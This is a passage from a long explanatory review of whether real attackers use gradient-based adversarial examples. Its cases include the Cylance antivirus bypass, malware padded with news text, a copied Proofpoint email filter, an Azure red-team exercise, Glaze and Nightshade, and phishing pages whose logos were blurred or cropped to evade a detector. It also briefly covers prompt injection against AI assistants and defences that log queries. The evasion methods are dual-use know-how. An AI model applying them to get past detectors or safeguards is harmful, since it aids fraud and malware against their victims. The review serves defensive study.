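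The QR codes show the most deliberate design. Of the 1,430 codes in the images, 595 could not be read by ZBar, a common open-source scanner, but still worked in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that customers would use. Making a code that fails in one program and works in another takes more care than blurring a photograph. But an advertiser who has both programs can find such a code by trial and error, and a QR scanner doesn't necessarily use a machine-learning model.

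Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be specific to China, where sites remove explicit content more strictly. In a smaller check on Twitter, they found only six such images among 80,000. The data are also weak evidence of what advertisers do now, because they date from 2018 and *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) describes illicit advertising as an arms race in which methods keep moving between platforms and formats.

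### Cylance, and criminals who padded their malware

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed it could make almost any malicious program look harmless to an antivirus product from Cylance. The product relied on a neural network included in the software. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how the firm reverse-engineered the product and studied how it scored files.

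The software measured 7,000 features of each file, many of which depended on the text inside it. It also made special allowances for certain trusted programs, including a popular online game. Skylight's staff guessed that the network was biased towards text from that game. They added the game's text to a version of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, and its score rose from −852 to 999 on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless).

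Skylight reported that the trick worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the success rate at about 85 per cent, and adds that the trick worked only half the time in Cylance's own tests. According to SC Media, Cylance also disputed Skylight's description of it as a "universal bypass".

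This is a strong demonstration against a real product, but Skylight does not describe using a gradient. Its staff could have computed one for the network itself, since they had extracted the model and could score any file. They lacked an easy way to turn a list of desired feature values back into a working program. Carlini's *Adversarial attacks that matter* lists unknown features and an unknown model among the difficulties of attacking malware detectors. Skylight overcame both by reverse engineering, then found one kind of feature that was easy to change.

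The attack came closest to optimisation when Skylight shortened the added text. Skylight kept only the strings that also appeared in the model's own list, which cut the text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes. This step used inside knowledge of the model, but it compared two lists and didn't use gradients. Skylight's staff also wrote that they were not AI experts, so the attack didn't depend on training in machine learning.

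Criminals had a chance to copy the attack. Cylance issued a fix on 21 July 2019, but in September Skylight wrote that the home edition was still vulnerable and published the text that defeated it.

A few months later, analysts found something similar in real malware. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) describes samples of two malware programs that steal personal data. The samples had passages from news stories inserted into them, some from reports on President Trump's impeachment. Vitali Kremez, an analyst at the security firm SentinelOne's research group, said the added text was meant to get past machine-learning detectors because it was typical of harmless software. In *Malware tries to trump security software with POTUS impeachment*, he compared the technique to the Cylance bypass.

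These are malicious attacks on detectors in use, so they are better evidence of criminal behaviour than Skylight's work. They are also adversarial examples in the broad sense, if the text changed a model's classification. But there is good reason to doubt that the criminals were following Skylight, because anyone copying its method would have used the published text, which Skylight had matched to Cylance's model. The reports describe news stories instead.

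The choice of text is also evidence against optimisation. One passage in the Emotet samples came from an interview recorded a few hours before that year's Super Bowl, and the criminals had already put it into their malware when Trend Micro published its report within a week of the game. Later samples used news about the coronavirus, according to TechRadar's *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection*. Attackers choosing words for their effect on a model's score would have no particular reason to use current headlines, so this pattern fits a program that inserts whatever is in the news.

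The coronavirus article also says that nobody yet knew whether the added news text had helped the criminals. Kremez inferred the criminals' purpose from the files. To confirm the effect, a detector's owner would have had to test the same malware with and without the text.

### A copied email filter and an attack on Azure

Will Pearce and Nick Landers came closer to the surrogate method when they attacked Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of emails it processed. An outsider could collect these scores and use them to train a copy of the model, according to MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2019-20634*. Pearce and Landers published their code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), along with a conference talk. AVID (2023) records that they used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that the live filter scored favourably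 and failed to detect.

Like Papernot and colleagues, the pair first copied the target model, but they may not have used the copy's gradients to craft their attack. According to the public records, they drew "insights" from the copy, with no mention of gradients. They could have learned which words raised or lowered the score by trying different words on the copy, so its existence does not prove that they computed gradients.

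Like Skylight's attack on Cylance, the ProofPoint evasion was an exercise. Neither PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* nor its *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* describes a criminal repeating the attack, although criminals could have read the published material.

The case closest to a textbook gradient attack on a working service involves Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes how a red team, a group that attacks a system to test its defences, obtained the target model and its data. The team prepared adversarial examples offline by "white-box optimization", checked them through an exposed interface, and then used them successfully against the live service. White-box optimisation normally means following the model's gradient, though the summary does not name the algorithm.

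People have carried out a complete optimised attack on a deployed commercial system, but they did it as a test and already had the model. An outside criminal would first have to steal the model, and someone who can do that may find more profitable things to steal. Anderson (2021) reported in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that ordinary measures such as access control and permissions were still the most important protection for machine-learning systems. He drew this lesson from a red-team engagement at Microsoft, where he then worked. He later co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, so the two sources are not independent.

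### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists have used gradient-based software on a much larger scale. Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago made two free programs, Glaze and Nightshade, for people who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* traces the idea to an artist named Van Deun, who asked the creators of Fawkes, the laboratory's earlier program for hiding faces from facial recognition, whether they could protect her art in the same way.

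According to Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab*, Glaze computes small changes that make a picture look very different to an AI model but almost the same to a person. It uses the gradients of a model the lab chose, in the hope that the changes will also affect the models companies train. This is the surrogate method again, but artists don't need to understand it to use Glaze. Nightshade goes further and aims to damage models trained on the altered pictures.

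People had downloaded Glaze 2.2 million times by early 2024, according to VentureBeat. Nightshade had more than 250,000 downloads within five days of its release, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. These figures overstate the number of users, because one person may download several versions and never alter a picture. Chicago Innovation gives an older total of 1.3 million downloads for Glaze and says that thousands of artists use its web version. Even a few thousand users would show that people outside laboratories use gradient-based perturbations.

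The artists alter their own pictures, which they are entitled to do, to disrupt the training of a model. This is closer to poisoning than to evasion, so it does not refute the narrower claim about criminals who evade detectors. The artists' task is also easier than a malware author's, because a slight change may stop a program from running but does not ruin a painting.

But Glaze weakens one common explanation for the absence of gradient attacks in crime, that criminals lack the skill. Once specialists have built the method into a program, people can use it without knowing the mathematics. Malware authors already disguise their files with ready-made programs called crypters, one of which inserted the news stories into TrickBot and Emotet. If a crypter's developer found gradients worthwhile, many customers could start using them without knowing it.

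Download counts don't show whether the artists' protection works. A change computed on one model may fail on another, and a company can compress, resize or filter pictures before training on them. The company can also take its time choosing and testing countermeasures after the artist publishes the picture. But Zhao's team, quoted by VentureBeat, says Nightshade is meant to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until licensing becomes a viable alternative. The team did not promise that it would stop training altogether, so a protection that companies can remove might still succeed if removing it from millions of pictures costs enough. An advertiser trying to get an image past a filter can judge success more easily, because the image either stays online or disappears.

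### Optimisation in MITRE's catalogue, and prompts written by hand

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades of evidence for the techniques in ATLAS. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a malicious actor has used it in a real incident. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates manual alteration of inputs as "Realized", but it rates optimised attacks only as "Demonstrated", whether they use the target model itself, queries to it or a surrogate model.

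This matches the cases above but adds little evidence, because MITRE can apply the top grade only when someone has recognised both an attack and its method. The "Realized" grade for manual alteration may also rest partly on the ATLAS phishing case, which is not independent of the study by Apruzzese and colleagues.

MITRE's grades for optimised attacks also leave out language models, because they apply only to "predictive" AI, such as classifiers and detectors. Researchers can use a language model's gradients to search for text that makes it disobey its instructions, but an attacker can also write such text by hand. MITRE grades prompt injection by how the text reaches the model, not by whether a person or an algorithm wrote it. It rates instructions that a user types directly as "Realized", and instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, as "Demonstrated".

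In the ATLAS cases involving Slack's AI assistant, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, researchers wrote instructions in ordinary English and got the systems to follow them. The people who took over the remoteli.io bot on Twitter had done much the same. An attacker who writes a prompt in English can read it, see why it failed and rewrite it, which is much harder with a string of characters that an algorithm has chosen.

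Attackers can also target these models through images, where optimisation is more useful because a program can adjust thousands of pixels without making a picture look odd. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images altered this way led commercial models to misidentify public figures, but researchers made those images too.

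## What did analysts find in the uncertain outputs of a working phishing detector?

After finding little in the AI Incident Database, Apruzzese and colleagues asked an unnamed leading cybersecurity firm whether its staff saw adversarial examples when reviewing security incidents by hand. The firm gave them data from a phishing detector in commercial use. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 screenshots of web pages that were hard for the detector to classify. They judged that 100 might be adversarial examples, and found no evidence that attackers had used gradients to make any of them.

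In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues trace the idea to a July 2022 seminar on machine-learning security, where several industry participants said that "real attackers guess". The data come from the same month.

### How the detector reaches a score

A page that imitates a bank has to look like the bank's own page but can't use the bank's web address, so a detector can look for this mismatch. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that some security companies have begun to deploy detectors that check whether a page resembles a well-known brand's.

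Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe two published detectors of this kind, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. Each uses one neural network to find the logo in a screenshot. A second, called a Siamese network, turns that logo and the logos in a reference list of brands into lists of numbers, then measures how close the screenshot logo's numbers are to each brand's. If the nearest match is PayPal's logo but the page's address does not belong to PayPal, the detector treats the page as phishing.

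The commercial detector also works from images, but it is an ensemble of classifiers with different tasks. One matches logos to brands, one makes visual comparisons, and one looks for forms that a visitor could fill in. The paper does not explain how the system combines their results into a single confidence score.

The detector acts on clear scores by itself and sends uncertain pages to the company's analysts for triage. The analysts' labels become training data for the next version. Researchers call this active learning because the model's uncertainty determines which inputs people label.

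The toy logistic regression from the first section shows why analysts should spend their time on uncertain pages. Suppose an analyst labels a page with features $x$ and score $p$, and let $y$ be 1 if the page is phishing and 0 if it is harmless. Training then adjusts the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which for this model is $(p - y)x$. If the score is also the true probability that the page is phishing, the expected size of the adjustment is proportional to

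$$p\,(1-p)\,\lVert x \rVert + (1-p)\,p\,\lVert x \rVert = 2p(1-p)\,\lVert x \rVert$$

This is largest at a score of 0.5, where it equals $0.5\,\lVert x \rVert$, and falls to about $0.02\,\lVert x \rVert$ at 0.99. If two pages have features of similar size, labeling the one scored 0.5 therefore changes the model about 25 times as much, on average, as labeling the one scored 0.99. The toy phishing page that the attacker pushed down to 0.43 would have been one of the most useful pages to label.

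Active learning also limits how long a trick stays useful to attackers. Once an analyst labels a phishing page that has a blurred logo, the company can train the detector on that page.

### From hundreds of thousands of pages to 100

The researchers limited their search to the 40 domains that, according to the company, phishing campaigns imitated most often in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month, and 9,174 of the outputs were uncertain. That is between 1 and 5 per cent, though it is unclear from the paper whether the total number of inputs covers all domains or only the 40.

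The company's analysts already had to triage these outputs to decide which pages were phishing. Two of the researchers then went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had 100. This took about 4,600 screenshots, half of the total, so they picked out roughly one in 46. They worked independently and met regularly to settle difficult cases, but they do not report how often they disagreed.

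They then studied the 100 more closely to find out why the detector had been uncertain, and in particular whether the gradient methods in research papers had caused any of the uncertainty.

The researchers could say only that these pages "could be" adversarial examples. They could not apply the paper's formal definition because they had no unaltered versions of the phishing pages to compare, and because an uncertain score is not clearly an incorrect one. In practice, they selected pages that looked as if someone had changed them to confuse a detector, which is the broad sense of "adversarial example".

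### The eleven strategies

The researchers sorted what they saw into eleven evasive strategies. The table below shows their counts. Its last column gives each strategy's likely effect, inferred from the paper's brief explanations and from how detectors of this type work.

| Strategy | Pages | Likely effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Company name style | 25 | The name appears in different lettering, so the logo matches the stored one less well |
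| Blurry logo | 23 | Letters and outlines run together |
| Cropping | 20 | Part of the name or logo is missing |
| No company name | 16 | There is no name to read |
| No visual logo | 13 | There is no logo to compare with the brand list |
| Different visual logo | 12 | The logo matches no brand, or the wrong one |
| Logo stretching | 11 | Letters and symbols have the wrong proportions |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 | Duplicates make it harder to find the login form or compare the layout |
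| Background patterns | 8 | The logo is harder to separate from what lies behind it |
| "Log in" obfuscation | 6 | Words that identify a login page are disguised |
| Masking | 3 | Something covers part of the name or logo |

The counts for the 100 pages add up to 147 because some pages combined strategies. If every page used at least one strategy, at least 53 used only one. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name, so 23 lacked one or both.

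The paper's text lists masking, cropping, stretching and blurring among the most common attacks, but masking has the lowest count in its table, at three. The statement is reasonable only for the four as a group, which make up 57 of the 147 counts.

According to the paper, all four techniques disrupt optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of text into text. OCR has to isolate and identify each letter, but blurring merges neighbouring letters, stretching distorts them, and cropping or masking removes some of them. A person who sees most of a familiar name can fill in the rest, but a program that extracts "Micr" or a string of wrong characters may fail to connect the page with Microsoft, and then it has no basis for flagging the address as suspicious.

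Changing the style of the company name is more likely to interfere with logo comparison than with OCR, which can usually read a name in a new typeface. In their own collection of phishing pages, Ji and colleagues found one where the phisher had replaced Facebook's lower-case name with "FACEBOOK" in another font. The name is still correct, but the letters are shaped differently from those in the genuine logo.

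Removing the logo is cruder, but it undermines detectors that identify brands by their logos. Ji and colleagues explain that without a logo, such a detector can't tell which brand a page is imitating, so it can't check whether the address belongs to that brand. An ensemble is less vulnerable because its other classifiers can still compare the page as a whole or find the login form. That may be why these pages received an uncertain score rather than a clean one.

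Some phishers stacked duplicate forms on top of one another or arranged forms or background pictures in a grid. Some disguised login words, and a caption in the paper gives "Passwrd" as an example. Even if OCR reads that word correctly, a detector that looks for "password" will not find it. If the detector compares the text with a fixed list of words, the misspelling has evaded a simple rule rather than a machine-learning model.

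### What the pages look like

Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of all 100 pages, so others can check whether the descriptions fit. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used some of the screenshots in an experiment with volunteers, described in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (The lead author is not the Yuan of *Stealthy Porn*.) The paper reproduces two of them, one with an odd pattern across its background and the other with a blurred logo. It also shows a third page, which asks the visitor for credit card details.

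Their experiment required pages that imitated any of 15 well-known brands, and 28 of the 100 qualified. Google and AT&T had seven imitations each, Microsoft had four, Outlook three, Apple, DHL and Dropbox two each, and PayPal one. None imitated Facebook, Amazon or Bank of America. The other 72 must have imitated companies outside the list, so the evasive pages did not all copy a few famous login screens.

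Yuan and colleagues say that most laypeople would notice some of the phishers' changes. Phishers could still have used gradients to choose noticeable changes, but they don't need to compute anything to leave out a logo or drop a letter from "password".

The same paper describes the phishers as more successful than the original study does. It says in one passage that the detector had over 9,000 false negatives in one month, and in another that over 9,000 phishing websites evaded it. A false negative is a malicious page that a detector classifies as harmless, but the 9,174 outputs in the original study were uncertain and went to analysts. Apruzzese was lead author of the original study and co-author of the later one, so this is probably a loose summary rather than a correction based on new data.

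Even for the 100 selected pages, the original paper's table reports only that the detector analysed them "poorly", and in the ATLAS account other components still caught them. The phishers had therefore avoided an immediate automatic verdict from the image classifiers, which helps them if the page stays reachable until an analyst reviews it. The paper doesn't report how long the pages waited for review or whether anyone entered a password in the meantime.

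### Most of the uncertainty came from ordinary novelty

The researchers judged that about 4,500 of the 4,600 screenshots had nothing to do with adversarial examples. These screenshots were out of distribution, meaning they differed significantly from everything in the detector's training data. The paper's two examples are a domain that had started using a new logo and shifting backgrounds of the kind Netflix uses. On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

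A detector's output can be uncertain because its reference data are out of date, even when the phisher has done nothing to evade it. Suppose a bank redesigns its logo and a phisher copies the new login page exactly. If the detector's reference list still contains only the old logo, the logo classifier may find no match, while the classifier that looks for forms detects a login page. The combined score could then easily land near the threshold.

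Ji and colleagues describe the same problem in published detectors, whose reference lists are fixed while companies redesign their pages and logos. They therefore tested detectors with an extended reference set as well as the original one. Their description supports the explanation that Apruzzese and colleagues give for the commercial system, although the published detectors may differ from it in other ways.

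A screenshot does not always show whether a phishing page is evasive or just novel. The researchers counted 12 pages with a "different visual logo" as evasive, but set aside pages that were unusual because of a company's new logo. To tell the two apart, they had to know which logos the company had used and infer what the phisher intended. A blurred logo is also ambiguous, because a careless phisher may have enlarged a small picture. Such cases could move some pages from one group to the other, but there were 45 times as many novel pages as evasive ones. Even if the researchers had missed several hundred evasive pages, ordinary novelty would remain the main cause of the uncertain outputs they inspected.

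This proportion applies only to uncertain outputs. A phishing page that received a confidently harmless score would never have entered the queue.

### The evasions used old tricks

Apruzzese and colleagues recognised many of the deliberate alterations from earlier attacks. They say that phishers have used tricks against OCR "for decades", citing a 2011 survey of image-spam filters by Biggio, Fumera and colleagues. Image spam is junk email that puts its message in a picture, where filters that read only text will miss it. When filters began to use OCR, spammers had a reason to distort the lettering. The survey shows that such tricks were known more than ten years before the phishing study, but it covers spammers, so it is weaker support for the claim about phishers.

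Spammers were distorting text to defeat OCR before Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013. A phisher in 2022 could have learned to blur or stretch a logo from other criminals, without knowing about that research. These older methods still confused a commercial deep learning system, so a more advanced detector doesn't necessarily force attackers to use more advanced methods.

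The evidence that phishers did not use gradients is stronger for some of the eleven strategies than for others. It is strongest where the phisher deleted something or misspelt a word, because these edits have an obvious purpose and leave little to optimise. Blurring and stretching can be done to different degrees, and a program could in principle search for the degree that lowers the detector's score most. The eight pages with background patterns are the hardest to judge by eye, because in a screenshot a pattern computed from a surrogate model might look much like one picked from a collection of stock images.

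### What the researchers do not claim

The paper's title says that real attackers don't compute gradients, but in the text Apruzzese and colleagues write only that the attackers' strategies seem to have little in common with gradient-based adversarial examples, and that "we cannot make such claims with certainty". On the poster, they call proving an attacker's method a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide.

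It is also uncertain whether the alterations caused the detector's difficulty at all. Yuan and colleagues note that they had no access to the commercial detector, so they could not verify that the alteration a person notices is the true or only reason for the evasion. A page with a blurred logo may also have an unusual layout, and the layout may have lowered the score instead. Restoring the logo and running the page through the detector again would help separate the two effects, but the original paper reports no such test.

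The researchers nevertheless say they are confident in their conclusion, because simple methods work and an attacker would sensibly prefer them to methods that need more computation. The screenshots can't confirm this argument about the attacker's incentives, but they do show that simple alterations were common among the suspicious pages and were enough to explain what the two researchers saw.

Two of the paper's authors also presented work on evasive phishing pages at the 2023 RSA conference, a large annual security industry meeting. *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (Anderson and Roundy, 2023), the announcement of the talk, mentions eleven evasion tactics, the same number as in the paper, so the talk almost certainly draws on the same pages and should not count as separate evidence. The announcement promises to "measure the use of automated adversarial-attack creation by phishers",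 but the paper contains no such measurement, and its authors explain why they could not make one.

They suggest that digital forensics might eventually settle the question, and cite two papers from 2022 as early steps. Judging by their titles, one traces the source of poisoned training data, and the other protects leaked models against adversarial examples computed with full access to the model. Both problems differ somewhat from working out how an unknown attacker made a phishing page.

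## What can triage of uncertain outputs prove, and what does it miss?

Companies triage uncertain pages mainly to label them, but the same work can help explain why a detector gave an uncertain result. To establish a cause, analysts would draw a random sample of uncertain pages and separate new designs from deliberate alterations. Two reviewers would assign causes independently. The analysts would then undo each suspected alteration and run the page through the detector again.

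In their study of July 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues separated new designs from alterations and used two independent reviewers. They did not draw their 100 pages at random, and they do not describe any test in which they undid an alteration. Their result is good evidence about the tricks visible in the uncertain queue, but much weaker evidence that no phisher used gradients. A successful gradient-based page might never have entered the queue, and the reviewers might not have recognised one that did.

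### Testing a cause

The reviewers picked pages that looked altered and stopped once they had 100, halfway through the queue. If the screenshots were in random order, the other half would contain about 100 more such pages. If they were sorted by date or imitated brand, the other half could look quite different, since one large campaign might fall entirely within it.

Undoing an alteration is the only step that tests a cause rather than suggesting one. In the toy model from the first section, the attacker lowered the share of outside links, made the domain look older and lowered the share of fields that ask for secrets, which together cut the score from 0.71 to 0.43. Restoring only the links raises it to 0.52, restoring only the domain's age to 0.48, and restoring only the form fields to 0.57, so the form fields mattered most. But all three scores are inside the triage band of 0.4 to 0.6,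 so an analyst who looked only at the detector's decision would conclude that none of the changes mattered.

Besides restoring a blurred logo, the analyst could blur the logos on phishing pages that the detector confidently blocks and see whether their scores fall. If they do, blurring can lower this detector's scores even without the original page's other oddities.

The analyst must run these tests on the version of the detector that produced the original score, because a later version may already have learned from the page. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose a procedure for investigating AI incidents and warn that unannounced model updates can make an earlier result impossible to reproduce. They recommend that investigators keep signed copies of a model's weights if they have access to the weights, and otherwise record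 inputs, outputs, times and the version number.

Even a perfect test of this kind can only explain the detector's score. It could show that blurring the logo caused that score, but not how the phisher chose the amount of blur.

### Attacks that never reach the queue

The detector sends the toy page to an analyst only when the gradient step is between about 0.08 and 0.22. A step of 0.2, for example, puts the page in the triage band. With smaller steps, the detector still blocks the page automatically. A step of 0.3 lowers the page's score to 0.29, and the detector allows it without review. The triage queue therefore collects attacks that partly worked, although a failed attempt among the blocked pages could reveal as much about the phisher's method.

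How many gradient-based pages end up in the uncertain band depends on the attacker's goal. Many research attacks look for the smallest change that alters the verdict, so they finish close to the threshold, and the uncertain queue is a sensible place to look for them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a defence that uses this tendency. It flags accounts that often submit inputs for which the model's two highest class probabilities are nearly equal.

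A phisher who can't see the detector's score has good reason to go well past the threshold, to allow for differences between his surrogate model and the real system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 competition that shows this is possible. Contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, and an evasion counted only if the score fell below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. Analysts who triage only scores near the threshold would not have seen those pages.

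### What a reviewer can recognise

Some gradient-based changes are too small to see. In the first section's example with 10,000 pixels, changing each pixel by less than three brightness levels lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.48. That page would enter the queue, but the reviewer would see an ordinary phishing page with a normal logo and no apparent reason for the uncertain score.

The 2022 reviewers considered whether each screenshot could be an adversarial example, but nothing visible on a page like this would suggest that it was. They attributed the discarded screenshots to novelty and did not report a separate group of familiar-looking pages with unexplained scores. There may have been none, or the reviewers may have counted some as novel. If a phisher started from the genuine logo file, an analyst could look for hidden changes by subtracting the genuine logo from the phishing page's copy,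 pixel by pixel. Resizing and compression would also leave differences, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack.

When a change is visible, it is hard to tell whether the attacker guessed or calculated it. If one phisher blurs a logo by eye and another uses the amount of blur that worked best on a surrogate model, their screenshots may be identical.

*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proves a related result for linear models. It describes an attacker by what he believes about the model, which changes he can make and what he wants to achieve. For any observed attack, and any assumptions about two of these, some version of the third makes that attack his best option. The defender therefore can't deduce from the attack alone which attacker made it.

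The toy attack, for example, changed the features by −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2. The fast gradient sign method would make the same changes for a model with weights (2, −1, 3), (1, −1, 1) or any others with the same signs. A phisher who had no model but had read that detectors count outside links, new domains and password fields as signs of phishing would also make these changes.

Choi and colleagues also wrote software that searches for an attacker whose best attack would match the observed ones. On simulated linear models, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but recovered much less about the attacker. They scored recovery on a scale where 1 is as good as knowing the truth and 0 is no better than the starting guess. The score for the limits on what the attacker could change fell from 1.00 with two features to 0.07 with sixteen, even though the software had some extra information about those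 limits.

The software could infer more when the model was more complex. In simulations with polynomial models, whose gradients vary from one input to another, it recovered the attacker's aims and limits almost completely. But its score for inferring what the attacker believed about the model was only about 0.5 with twelve features, and increasing the observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly improved it. Those beliefs matter most here, because the dispute is about whether phishers had a model to work from.

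A phishing analyst would also have less information. The software needs both the original and the altered input, and it is built on the assumption that the attacker was optimising something, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

Not knowing the attacker may matter less for defence. Choi and colleagues used the inferred beliefs to make models on real datasets more robust, and got 89 to 100 per cent of the improvement that the true beliefs would have given. But the available improvements were small, and the test again used attackers who did optimise.

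### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose the 2022 reviewers had drawn their 100 pages at random from a large group in which a share $p$ were gradient-based, and could recognise every case. The chance of finding none, as they did, would be

$$(1-p)^{100}$$

The probability of finding no cases in 100 pages falls to 5 per cent when the true rate $p$ is about 0.03, so zero cases in 100 gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3 per cent. The bound applies only to pages like those the reviewers selected, which imitated one of 40 commonly copied domains in July 2022, received an uncertain score and looked altered. It does not cover pages with invisible changes or pages that the detector confidently allowed.

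The bound also depends on how reliably reviewers recognise gradient-based pages. If they recognise only a share $r$ of those they see, the chance of finding none becomes $(1-rp)^{100}$, and the upper bound rises to about $0.03/r$. That is 6 per cent if they recognise half of the cases and 30 per cent if they recognise one in ten. If they recognise fewer than about three in a hundred, the result rules out nothing. Nobody has measured $r$ for this study. A company could do so by adding its own gradient-based pages to the queue and counting how many the reviewers recognise.

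The study was limited more by which pages entered the queue and what the reviewers could recognise in them than by sample size. The reviewers looked at half the queue, so if the order was random, each gradient-based page had about an even chance of being in that half. If there were five such pages, the chance that all five were in the other half is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. If the reviewers could recognise every case, visible or not, finding none would be strong evidence against there being five or more gradient-based pages among all 9,174.

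What reviewers find depends heavily on how many gradient-based pages enter the queue. Suppose phishers made 1,000 such pages that month and 2 per cent of them received uncertain scores. About 20 would enter the queue, and the reviewers would see about ten. A rate of 2 per cent is not extreme, since between 1 and 5 per cent of all the detector's outputs that month were uncertain. The reviewers would almost certainly have found some if they could recognise every case, but if they recognised only one in ten, the chance of finding none would be about 37 per cent.

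Reviewers can learn less from the uncertain queue as attacks improve. If better attacks meant that only 0.1 per cent of the pages received uncertain scores, one page would enter the queue on average, and the chance that the reviewers saw none would be about 61 per cent.

### Checking what the detector allowed

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the pages that the detector confidently allowed. If a detector allows 300,000 pages in a month and 1,000 of them are gradient-based phishing pages, a random sample of about 900 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and 900 is far fewer than the 4,600 screenshots the 2022 reviewers went through. If there were only ten such pages, the sample would need about 78,000 pages for the same chance.

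Auditors could improve their odds of finding gradient-based attacks by sampling pages that are more likely to be phishing, such as those with a login form on a recently registered domain. If such a rule selected a tenth of the allowed pages and included all 1,000 gradient-based ones, a sample of about 90 would be enough. But the rule could exclude the attacks the auditors want to find.

An auditor has to establish that a page is phishing without relying on the detector's verdict. For most pages, a person can do this by comparing the brand shown with the web address. This would reveal that the detector had missed a page, but the auditor would still have to work out why, and the cause would be as hard to recognize as before.

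Reports from victims can also help find pages the detector missed. When a customer reports a stolen password, the company can look up the score the detector gave the page, provided it stored the page, the score and the version of the detector. These reports would complement triage by eye, because a page with invisible changes is probably more likely to deceive a customer than one with a badly distorted logo. But many victims never find out which page took their password, and others don't report it, so reports can't show how common such pages are.

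### Looking for probing in query logs

An attacker who estimates a gradient from a detector's responses must send the detector many nearly identical inputs. A log of inputs can therefore reveal an attack that no single input would, and researchers have built several systems to look for these near-duplicates.

The system in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* saves each user's recent queries for a limited time. It flags a new query if its average distance from the most similar earlier ones is too small. The researchers set the threshold so that the system would flag only 0.1 per cent of the model's training images if someone submitted them in random order. The original version compares queries only within one account, so an attacker with several accounts can get around it, as Lee and colleagues point out.

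*Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that compares queries from all users. It computes short codes (hashes) from pieces of each image and flags an image that shares too many with an earlier one. The researchers tested it against five attacks, some of which estimate gradients and some of which search without them, so an alarm is evidence of automated probing but not necessarily of gradient use. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) instead links similar queries into graphs to find long-running attacks hidden in ordinary traffic. It screens the graphs with quick statistics and passes suspicious ones to a classifier.

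Ordinary inputs can also be very similar. Stills from one security camera share most of their background, and a phishing detector may see many copies of the same fake login page. Lee and colleagues therefore added a check on the model's scores. In an attack, each query depends on the results of earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift over time, while the scores for harmless camera stills should not. Their system first looks for groups of similar queries, then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether the values in a series are correlated with earlier values.

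They hid the first 50 queries of various attacks among thousands of ordinary images and camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks for two common image datasets.

| System | Attack queries caught, small images (CIFAR-10) | False alarms | Attack queries caught, larger photographs (ImageNet) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
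| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

The paper's summary gives its false alarm rate as "at most 0.06", but 6 per cent is the ImageNet average, and the rate for one attack was 9 per cent. Even at 6 per cent, a company that received 300,000 harmless inputs a month would have 18,000 false alarms, about twice the number of pages in the 2022 queue. The rate might be lower in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many similar images in their test.

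Attackers can also adapt. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one pixel in each of the pieces it uses to compute its codes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that a randomised attack on ImageNet models evaded Blacklight every time.

Lee and colleagues tested their own system against OARS, a method that first probes a defence to learn how much noise will get past it. OARS produced no successful example within 50,000 queries against the part of their system that looks for similar queries. It succeeded against Blacklight for 35 or 55 per cent of images on ImageNet, depending on the attack it was combined with. But the test used only 20 images, and with zero successes in 20, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 14 per cent. They also did not test their system against the randomised attack that defeated Blacklight.

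For phishing, query logs have a more basic limitation, which is that they can't rule out the use of a surrogate model, because that requires no probing of the target. An empty log would be evidence only against gradient estimation by queries. Someone probing the commercial detector in the 2022 study would also have had to publish many versions of a page and watch a blocklist. To detect this, the company would need to link those versions rather than count requests from one account.

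Some companies may block probing without finding out what it was for. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the first layer of Facebook's spam defences looks for automation and prevents attacks that rely on many queries in a short time. That layer can block a script without anyone establishing whether the script was estimating a gradient.

### Identifying how an input was made

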